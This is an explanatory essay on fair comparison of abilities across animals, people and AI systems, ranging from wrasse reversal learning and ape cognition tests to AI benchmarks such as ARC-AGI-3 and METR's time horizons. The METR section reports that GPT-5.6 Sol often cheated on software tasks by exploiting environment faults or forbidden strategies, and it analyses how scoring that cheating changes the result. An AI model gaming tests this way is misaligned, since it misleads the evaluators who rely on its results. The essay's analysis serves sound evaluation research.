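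The conditions also differed in other ways. The adult wrasse came from the wild, whereas all the primates were born in captivity and got plenty of food. The wrasse waited 15 minutes between trials, but the apes waited only 90 seconds because longer waits made them leave and refuse to come back. Even so, the apes hit or grabbed the trays during the later sessions. Salwiczek and colleagues attribute the apes' poor results on the reversal to frustration, since apes usually do well at reversal learning and outperform capuchins.

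Even within this study, the wrasse did not stay ahead of the capuchins. All eight capuchins learned the first stage after the experimenters changed the procedure, for example by shortening the waits and putting a barrier between the trays. Seven of them then learned the reversal in six to nine sessions, the same range as the wrasse.

Later experiments looked for the feature that made the task hard. Prétôt's doctoral dissertation, *Factors Influencing Species Performance in a Cross-Taxon Comparative Research Program* (2017), considers several possible causes separately: the cue that distinguishes the options, the sight of the food, the presence of a human experimenter, and a failure to reason backwards from the second reward. Separating the causes in this way is close to Bitterman's remedy.

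Prétôt, Bshary and Brosnan (2016), in *Factors influencing the different performance of fish and primates*, tested capuchins and wrasse on two new versions of the task. In one, the food differed in colour and the plates were identical, since monkeys looking for fruit attend to the fruit more than to what it sits on. In the other, the food was out of sight, because primates have trouble resisting food they can see. The capuchins improved on both versions, and the wrasse did as well on both as on the original.

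Monkeys also learned a computer version in which they chose with a joystick, and overall they did as well as the fish had in the original study. This version removed the human experimenter and made the monkeys choose one option at a time. When they can use both hands, they may try to grab both pieces of food at once. Grey parrots, which choose with their beaks, had learned the original task easily, which fits the idea that having hands makes the task harder. But Zentall and colleagues found that pigeons, which also choose with their beaks, failed the task and came to prefer the permanent option.

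Their explanation starts with how often each option leads to food. Suppose a pigeon tries each option first once. It eats once from each when it starts with the ephemeral option, but only from the permanent one when it starts there. The permanent option has then supplied food twice and the ephemeral option once, so an animal that credits each option with the food it found there will wrongly prefer the permanent one. Juvenile wrasse that failed the task also came to prefer the permanent plate.

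To test this explanation, Zentall and colleagues changed the colour of the permanent option whenever a pigeon chose the ephemeral one first, so that the original colour no longer got the extra credit. The pigeons stopped preferring the permanent option, but they did not learn to prefer the ephemeral one. Adding a delay worked better. Pigeons that had to wait 20 seconds between choosing and getting the first food chose the ephemeral option 90% of the time by the end of 400 trials. Rats improved in much the same way. Zentall and colleagues suggest that the delay makes the animals less impulsive, or makes the two rewards seem to arrive almost together.

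No single change helps every species. In *Comparative performance of orangutans (Pongo spp.), gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla), and drills*, Prétôt, Mickelberg and colleagues (2020) found that orang-utans improved when the food differed in colour but not when cups covered it. Only a few gorillas, and none of the drills (a type of monkey), succeeded on either version. The animals also had different amounts of experience with cognitive tests, so the differences between these species are hard to interpret. Many people fail the task too, with or without a delay, perhaps because neither choice seems wrong when both lead to a reward.

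Prétôt, Miller and Leyden (2025), in *From learning to reversal learning*, tested whether the task simply suits fish. They gave 14 dottybacks, small reef predators that do not clean other fish, up to 200 trials with the original plates. Three succeeded within 100 trials and five within 200. Random choice would produce about two and four successes, so there is little sign that the dottybacks learned anything. Only one of the five then succeeded on the reversal, which is also about what chance would produce. But the dottybacks came from fish farms and were often slow to respond, and the food they ate before testing may have reduced their motivation.

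The same paper compares two populations of cleaner wrasse. The six adults in the original study came from the Philippines. Of 14 wrasse from Moorea, in French Polynesia, nine learned the first stage and only two of those learned the reversal. Wrasse from reefs with dense populations tend to do better at the task, which suggests that experience matters within the species as well. The apparatus also affects performance. *The performance of cleaner wrasse, Labroides dimidiatus, in a reversal learning task* reports that wrasse did better on a different reversal task when they had to swim further before choosing.

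Adult wrasse learn the original plate task faster than capuchins, but the capuchins catch up when the cue, the visibility of the food or the way of choosing changes. Nobody has clearly shown the capuchins overtaking the wrasse, and the wrasse still needed less help with a problem that resembles what they do every day. Salwiczek and colleagues think the wrasse's skill lies in noticing what matters in the task rather than in sophisticated reasoning.

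### Ayumu and the students

In the wrasse dispute, experimenters mostly changed the task. In a dispute about chimpanzee memory, they changed how much practice people had.

In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu remembered numerals better than university students did. *A Circuit Model for Working Memory* describes their task. Numerals appeared briefly in scattered places on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. With five numerals, a random guess at the order had a 1 in 120 chance of being right. Ayumu stayed accurate even when the numerals were visible for only about a fifth of a second, while the students did much worse at that speed than with longer exposures.

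But Ayumu had trained extensively on similar tasks, unlike the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people who practised could match his accuracy. A year later, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found that two university students clearly outperformed him after enough practice. This result removes the main reason to think chimpanzees have a kind of memory for numerals that people lack.

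The reversal does not show that people have better memories than chimpanzees in general, because the results show only what a few practised volunteers and one chimpanzee, Ayumu, can achieve. It is also unclear what equal practice would mean. The students had used numerals since childhood, whereas Ayumu had to learn them in a laboratory, so giving both the same number of trials would not give them the same preparation.

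Ayumu may also be unusual for a chimpanzee. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* compares how quickly four chimpanzees, including Ayumu, and five people new to the task responded when touching four numerals in order. The people took about 1 second when all the numerals had one digit and about 1.5 seconds when all had two. Ayumu and Cleo took about 0.7 seconds in either case. The other two chimpanzees, Ai and Pal, slowed down for two-digit numerals much as the people did. Practice could again explain why Ayumu was faster than the people, but comparing Ai with them would have given a different impression of chimpanzees.

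### Children and great apes

Rearing, which is harder to change than practice, is central to a dispute about tests that Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave to children and great apes in 2007. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, such as keeping track of hidden objects. The children did much better on social problems, such as using someone's pointing gesture to find a reward. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another.

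Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that in this study and eight others like it, the groups differed in more than species. The 105 children in Herrmann's study were two years old and lived with their families, while the 138 apes were between 3 and 21 and lived in institutions. Unlike most of the apes, the children had seen people point at things every day. Only the apes took the tests in cages. The two groups also differed in how researchers recruited them and in details of the procedure.

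Some of these differences give the children an obvious advantage. One of the other studies admitted only infants who already pointed, but did not require this of its apes. In another, the experimenters could not teach children aged two to seven to point at a person, so they let the children put a hand on a handprint instead. The chimpanzees still had to gesture through a hole in a plastic barrier.

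Distance seems to have affected the results of a study that tested whether infants and apes would communicate about things they could not reach. About half of the infants pointed at a toy from where they were, while all ten apes first moved as close as they could to the food. The researchers concluded that only humans understand what they have in common with the person they are pointing for. But the toys were less than 2 metres away, and the food was 6 metres away. When Leavens and other colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at distances like those the infants had faced, about half signalled without moving closer. The groups still differed in other ways, but matching the distance was enough to remove the reported difference.

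There is less evidence about cages. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* cites a review of 71 studies that tested whether dogs or non-human primates could use cues such as pointing to find hidden food. Of the primates, 99% were tested with a barrier, compared with less than 1% of the dogs, and those few dogs did worse than dogs tested without one in the same study. Children aged 18 and 36 months found the food almost every time with or without a barrier, so the test was too easy to show whether a barrier makes it harder for them, although the barrier did make them gesture more and reach less.

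The pattern in Herrmann's results is also hard to explain by a general handicap, such as discomfort in a cage. That should have lowered the apes' scores on physical problems too, but the chimpanzees did about as well as the children on those. Inexperience with human gestures fits the pattern much better, because it would mainly lower scores on the social problems.

Leavens and colleagues find support for this explanation in an earlier study of pointing, which compared 48 children with eight apes. The children did better on average, but two of the apes, an orang-utan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up among people and did about as well as the children. Two animals are a very small sample, and people may have chosen to raise them because they seemed promising.

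Jamie Russell and colleagues tested the role of rearing more directly in 2011, using physical and social problems like Herrmann's. Apes that had grown up in rich communication with people did better than apes from ordinary laboratories and zoos, especially at communicating. Their scores were close to those Herrmann had reported for children. A different upbringing therefore removed most of the gap, though it did not put the apes ahead. Children may still learn these skills from less experience than apes need. Leavens and colleagues do not rule this out, and claim only that no sound study has yet shown an essential difference in how apes and children use simple gestures.

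Other researchers gave the same set of tests to baboons and other monkeys from Africa and Asia. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that apes did not generally do better than monkeys on either physical or social problems. This could mean that apes have less of an advantage over monkeys than many researchers believed, or that the tests don't show what apes can do. The baboons had already taken part in similar experiments with people, which may have helped them.

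Leavens and colleagues also think that researchers apply a stricter criterion to apes than to infants. When a one-year-old points at something without wanting it, many researchers infer a wish to share interest, but some of them look for another explanation when an ape does the same. Neither the infant nor the ape can say what it meant. Leavens and colleagues argue that the same behaviour should count equally for both, and that no test of this kind can reveal the mental state behind it. The primatologist Christophe Boesch complained of a similar double standard in research on animal culture. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts his point that nobody demands proof that human cultural differences spread only by imitation or teaching.

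Using the same criterion for both species would not settle which upbringing makes the comparison fair. Captive apes from ordinary institutions show what such apes usually do, while apes raised by people show what an ape can learn in unusual circumstances. To separate the effects of species and upbringing completely, researchers would also need children raised like institutional apes, and raising children that way would be unethical.

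## Whether a test can be fair to people and machines

A machine, like an animal, may fail a test despite having the ability the test is meant to measure. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that AI researchers should follow linguists and developmental psychologists in distinguishing what a system knows (its competence) from what it does when it has to use that knowledge (its performance). An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge needed to do so.

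Infants apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, even though they drop their favourite toys as if they did not. Psychologists tested this with puppet shows, so that the result did not depend on the infants' clumsy hands. Some objects in the shows floated without support, and the infants stared longer at those than at objects resting on a surface. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in competence. A chimpanzee might fail to learn English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

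### Evening out the conditions

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, mostly from research on networks that recognise images. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Researchers can make a network mistake an orange for a power drill by changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Human eyes blur such small changes, so the network's mistake may not reflect a deep difference between human and machine vision. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. The changes had to add doglike features to make the networks call a cat a dog, and people who briefly saw the altered picture also called it a dog.

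Researchers can also give people a machine's limitation. Some networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can't describe a pattern as grey and white bars on a swirling background. When Firestone and a colleague had people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

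A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and machines. In one study, people's accuracy at recognising small pieces of a picture dropped suddenly when the pieces shrank below a critical size, while neural networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had selected the pieces by testing people. When another team selected pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped suddenly as well.

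One difference remained. Nine networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but they did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people need six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Firestone thinks this reflects a real difference between people and networks of this type, since the task was simple and both had the same two answers to choose from. Researchers had suggested that some visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, which carry signals back to earlier layers of a network. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that networks might not need them.

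### Standards that people would also fail

Comparisons can also go wrong by judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of what people can do, which Buckner (2021) calls "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*. He thinks this mistake affects the common complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people. For example, AlphaGo played over 100 million games of Go against versions of itself, whereas its opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life.

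Buckner replies that critics undercount human experience. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it from different angles, because human vision takes in about ten to twelve images per second. The brain may also replay those views many times during sleep. Buckner suggests that what looks like one example might fairly count as tens of thousands. This correction is reasonable, although thousands of views of one toy probably teach less than thousands of pictures of different toys. In Go, Lee would have had to replay every game he ever played about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total.

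Buckner is also suspicious of words such as "real" and "genuine". Some critics reserve "real" learning for agents that can demonstrate what they have learned from formal definitions, and so deny that neural networks do it. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk. He adds that people can define the same competence in different ways, so a disagreement about what matters may look like a disagreement about facts.

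Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make a similar criticism of research on language models. Researchers readily ask whether a model got a good score for the wrong reasons, but they seldom ask this about a bad score. One result is what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability, even though something else in the task may have caused it.

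One way to test a model's grammar is to show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better. Another is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, because it doesn't also require them to answer questions about grammar.

A study of more complicated sentences shows how much test conditions can affect a comparison between people and language models. People beat the models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested without any preparation. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

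A machine's test result can also depend on how much computation it is allowed. One experimental model read about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks into jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It had to say whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. A tester who stopped it early would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

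Millière and Rathkopf call the other mistake mechanistic chauvinism, dismissing a model's success because the model uses a different method from people. They argue that a model with its own general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way. A model that only looks up sums in a stored table can't add, because it has no way to work out a sum that isn't in the table.

### When help does the work

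*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this bias with the opposite mistake of seeing human-like abilities too easily in a model's output. Tests designed for people make this mistake more likely. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that exams such as those for medical licences are based on assumptions that do not hold for AI systems, which can memorise far more than people can and exploit shortcuts that people would miss.

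Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, noticed a possible example in a mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests the 2025 problems were easier, but language models did worse. One explanation is that the models' training data included some of the older problems.

Help during the test can cause the same problem. Language models matched people at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders of the models replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. If the test is meant to measure analogy, letting a model run code may only remove an irrelevant obstacle. But a program might also search for the rule, which is part of what the test was meant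 to measure.

One way to tell whether help supplies the ability being tested is to give the same help to someone who lacks that ability. Pen and paper help with long multiplication only if a person knows the method, whereas a calculator helps everyone because it supplies the ability. This check is harder to apply to AI models, because researchers rarely have two models that differ only in the ability being tested.

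Retraining raises a related problem. Many networks call a picture of a cat with elephant skin an elephant, because they rely on texture. After training on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object, they relied on shape, as people do. Firestone concludes that they could have used shape all along, but their earlier training had not required it. However, the retraining changed the networks, so the result is better evidence of what such networks can learn than of what the original ones could do. The same question applies to the apes that grew up among people.

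*Just aware enough* (2026) reports a definition by Harding and Sharadin that is meant to avoid both mistakes. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries", and its success is not a coincidence. This excludes success through memorisation or gaming the test. The definition doesn't specify which conditions are suitable, and much of the argument about three prominent tests of AI models has been over that question.

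### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), researchers at Apple tested "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder step by step. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. Models had to list every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

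Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles, and both types scored close to zero on hard ones. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote more before answering, but they began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

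*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that some of the puzzles did not test what they were meant to test. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Tower of Hanoi answers could exceed the limit of about 64,000 tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write. If each move takes ten tokens, the list of moves needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, before counting any reasoning. The comment also argued that solution length is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty, and that testers should accept other forms of answer to separate understanding a method from carrying it out.

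In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The early failures remain, and neither the length limit nor the unsolvable puzzles can explain them. Models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take only 127 or 255 moves, and with eight disks the first mistake came after about 40 moves. Most models failed at River Crossing from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

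Explaining the method hardly helped, and this finding also survives. When the prompt contained a step-by-step procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at about the same number of disks. To answer the objection that the models already knew this procedure, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the checkers puzzle and got much the same result.

The sudden collapse is weaker evidence of a limit on reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however many disks there are, its chance of a perfect solution still falls very quickly as disks are added.

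| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Such a model would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, which is roughly where the real models went wrong with ten disks. Explaining the method to it would also help little, because its errors would be occasional slips. Shojaee and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, but a model that always picks the most probable next word can still pick a wrong one.

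Occasional slips can't explain the failures on River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. They also agree with their critics that a puzzle's computational complexity does not show how hard it is for a model.

The reduced effort on harder puzzles is also real, but its cause is disputed. The comment attributes it to models having some awareness of how much they can write. Shojaee and colleagues see a limit on reasoning, because the models stopped far short of the maximum length. Expecting to run out of space might explain why a model gives up on a list of a thousand moves, but it is unlikely to explain why a model gives up on a list of 11.

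They also defend their refusal to let models write programs. A teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. Programs for these puzzles are also well known, so a model might remember one. Both are good reasons to forbid programs when testing whether a model can carry out a long procedure without help, but they are less persuasive when testing whether it knows how to solve the puzzle, because someone who can write a correct program for any number of disks understands a good deal about it. Many people would also make a mistake writing out 255 moves without pegs to look at, and the experiment included no people for comparison.

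The puzzle results therefore show that leading models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures and at some short puzzles with unfamiliar constraints. They are poor evidence that those models could not reason at all, and they provide little evidence about the models that have replaced them.

### The memory of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does, what counts as winning, and how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so wandering about before finding the solution lowers the score, but thinking between actions does not.

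An AI model takes the test through a harness, software that determines what the model sees, keeps in memory and can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with ARC Prize's harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves.

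OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from one action to the next and a summary replaced the discarded part of the record, which is called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score for its own model, but ARC Prize later found a larger difference when it ran a similar comparison.

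That comparison used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses on a set of non-public games. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort.

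| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with no reasoning effort, it scored 34 points higher than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. This slightly weakens OpenAI's explanation, because with no reasoning effort the model presumably had little private reasoning to keep, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Compaction may therefore have mattered at least as much as retained reasoning. Runs with only one of the two settings switched on would help settle this.

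Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to solve the games.

The comparison looks quite different when measured by cost. That run cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. At those rates, the same money would have paid people to complete nearly a thousand games.

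Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the fairer score depends on whether retained reasoning belongs to the agent or to its environment. OpenAI treats it as part of the agent. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and lets them keep it in ChatGPT. People also remember their recent thoughts, and ARC Prize's human testers could use theirs from one move to the next. On this view, testing a model with the Standard harness is like testing a person with amnesia who has only a notebook.

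ARC Prize has a reasonable case for treating the Standard harness as part of the environment. The harness gives every model the same simple interface, so differences in score don't depend on which company has built the best memory features. It also provides all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage under these conditions. The Provider Adapter keeps private reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read. TNW adds that the 99.9% score belongs to "an assembled system", whereas OpenAI sells a model. But TNW acknowledges that any developer can use the same features.

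The two settings don't seem to supply the ability to play. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar settings in OpenAI's experiment and still scored only 38.3%, though on different games. The harness also keeps or summarises only what the model has already seen or worked out. By contrast, ARC Prize separately tested a harness that let the model run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize describes that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers did not even have a scratch pad.

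The Provider Adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people keep their thoughts between moves. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models with one another, but it does not handicap them all equally, because losing earlier reasoning will do more harm to a model trained to rely on it, just as a day without food affects a rat more than a goldfish. Researchers could also apply Firestone's second method and give people the machine's limitation, for example by handing each move to a new person who has only the previous players' notes.

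Nobody should compare two models using scores from different harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, when it should have used Astra's 62.7%. It also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. Anyone who compared that result with Astra's 62.7% would rank Claude Opus 5 above Astra instead of below it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses, and ARC Prize has said that it will label each one.

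### Three time horizons for one model

Both ARC-AGI-3 scores count the same behaviour as success, but a dispute over what counts as success arose in June 2026, when the research group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports its results as a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI agent completes half of the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. It may finish them in ten minutes, and it may fail at some shorter ones.

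GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) gives three estimates, depending on how it scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
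| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the five tasks are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so it would extend beyond tasks of this length only if cheating counted as success.

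METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. The result depends too heavily on which attempts METR detects as cheating and how it treats them. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of the interval for the 71-hour figure is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

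Each rule also rests on a different assumption about competence. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it did not cheat, but it may have cheated on the tasks where it was stuck. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. That may interest someone worried about what a model could do without permission, but it is a poor measure of how well the model writes software. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a successful cheat is not evidence of the intended capability, because it comes from gaming the test.

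METR based its overall judgement on other evidence. It concluded from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR also thinks that how much the model cheats may depend on the harness's prompts and the wording of the instructions. If so, researchers could apply Bitterman's remedy by fixing the faults in the environment, varying how clearly the instructions forbid cheating, and rerunning the same tasks. If the model honestly solved tasks it had cheated on before, that would show that 11.3 hours was too low. If it failed them however clear the rules were, cheating would be a less likely explanation for the low figure. A fair comparison would also apply the same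 rule to people, who Buckner argues are notorious for gaming rewards too.

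## What it takes to show that a system exceeds human capability

A fair test can compare a machine with people on one task, but the claim that machines exceed human intelligence covers far more than one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote two influential definitions. In 1965 I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

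Neither definition specifies tasks, a scoring rule or test conditions. Taken literally, Good's is impossible to meet, because noughts and crosses is an intellectual activity of a sort, and a careful adult can play it perfectly, which no machine can surpass. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for such exceptions but does not limit how much they can matter. His "domains of interest" leaves open whose interest counts, and a bank, a nursery and a fishing village would list different domains.

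The human side of the comparison is just as vague. Good's "any man however clever" suggests that the machine has to beat the best chess player at chess and the best historian at history, which no single person could do. Bostrom's definition refers only to "humans". Elsewhere in his book, he describes a machine that roughly matches a human baseline and a later one that matches all of humanity combined. A machine could pass the first threshold and still fall far short of the second.

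### Could a machine be larger than a person?

Some people think filling in these details is hopeless. In the WIRED essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence.

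Kelly also predicts that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do. He points out that machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This prediction gives "smarter than humans" a meaning, "better at everything humans do", and would itself be meaningless if the phrase were.

Kelly's reason for the prediction is that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. But a machine can exceed human capability without matching specialist machines. Suppose a person has 50 units of capacity spread evenly over ten abilities, 5 for each. A machine with 100 units can put 10 into each and beat the person at all ten. Another machine that puts all 100 into one ability will beat the general machine at that one, as Kelly says, but both machines will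 still beat the person at it.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies arguments like Kelly's. It appeared on 1 April, more than three weeks before his essay, so it is not a reply to him. It gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. According to one, "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and any future machine will be larger than a human on some measures and smaller on others.

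The parody shows that a comparison can make sense even when there are many measures and no agreed formula for combining them. An ocean liner is taller, wider and heavier than any person, so nobody has to choose between these measures to call it larger. Someone could invent a measure on which the liner is smaller, such as height divided by weight, but that would not be a measure of size.

Big objects tend to be big in every direction, but a program can be superb at chess and unable to cook. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* therefore does not show that any machine exceeds people in every ability, as an ocean liner exceeds them in every dimension. Even "larger" becomes unclear when measures of size conflict. A flagpole is taller than a cow, but most people would hesitate to call it bigger. Garfinkel and colleagues admit in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed people "in narrow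 dimensions". Only tests can show whether an AI system exceeds people in a few abilities or across the full range.

Two of their other jokes concern how to set up the human side of the comparison. One is that humans have no maximum size, because they can always stand on a chair or on each other's shoulders. In the same way, if people may always have more time, tools and colleagues, no machine will ever count as exceeding them. The other is that no machine could be larger than the same machine together with a human. This is true of size, because sizes add up, but it need not be true of ability, since a weak chess player who overrules a strong program will usually make it play worse. Even where the pair does better than the machine alone, the machine alone may do better than the person alone.

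### What "exceeds" can mean

A system might exceed people by doing better at every task on a stated list, by getting a higher total score when the tasks have stated weights, or by outperforming people when the two compete or when one takes over the other's work.

To show that a system is better than humans at every task, researchers need a result for each task on their list. They don't have to weight the tasks, but a single loss refutes the claim, and some losses will happen by chance. Suppose a machine really is better at all 100 tasks on a list, and each test independently has a 95% chance of showing it. The chance that all 100 tests show it is only 0.6%. A tester who requires a win on every test will therefore almost always reject the true claim, while one who ignores a few losses may miss real weaknesses. Repeating the tests that the machine lost would help distinguish chance losses from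 real weaknesses, but it wouldn't reveal weaknesses on tasks missing from the list.

A claim that a system exceeds humans in total can hold even if the system does worse on a few tasks, but it requires scores in comparable units and a reason for the weights. It is most convincing when the system leads under every reasonable set of weights. Bostrom made the reverse claim in 2014, when he wrote that the most advanced AI was far below humans on "any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". A total can also hide a failure that matters more than its weight suggests. No law firm would use a system that drafts excellent contracts but emails confidential drafts to the other side, even if its average score were high.

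A contest shows only who won against a particular opponent, although contests seem to avoid both problems. If a program beats the world champion at chess, for example, nobody has to choose a scoring rule. But contest results can also be circular. If three players' levels vary from day to day and the player with the higher level on the day wins, A can beat B more often than not, B can beat C more often than not, and C can still beat A more often than not.

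| Player | Equally likely levels | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Human champion | 2, 4 or 9 | 5 |
| Program X | 1, 6 or 8 | 5 |
| Program Y | 3, 5 or 7 | 5 |

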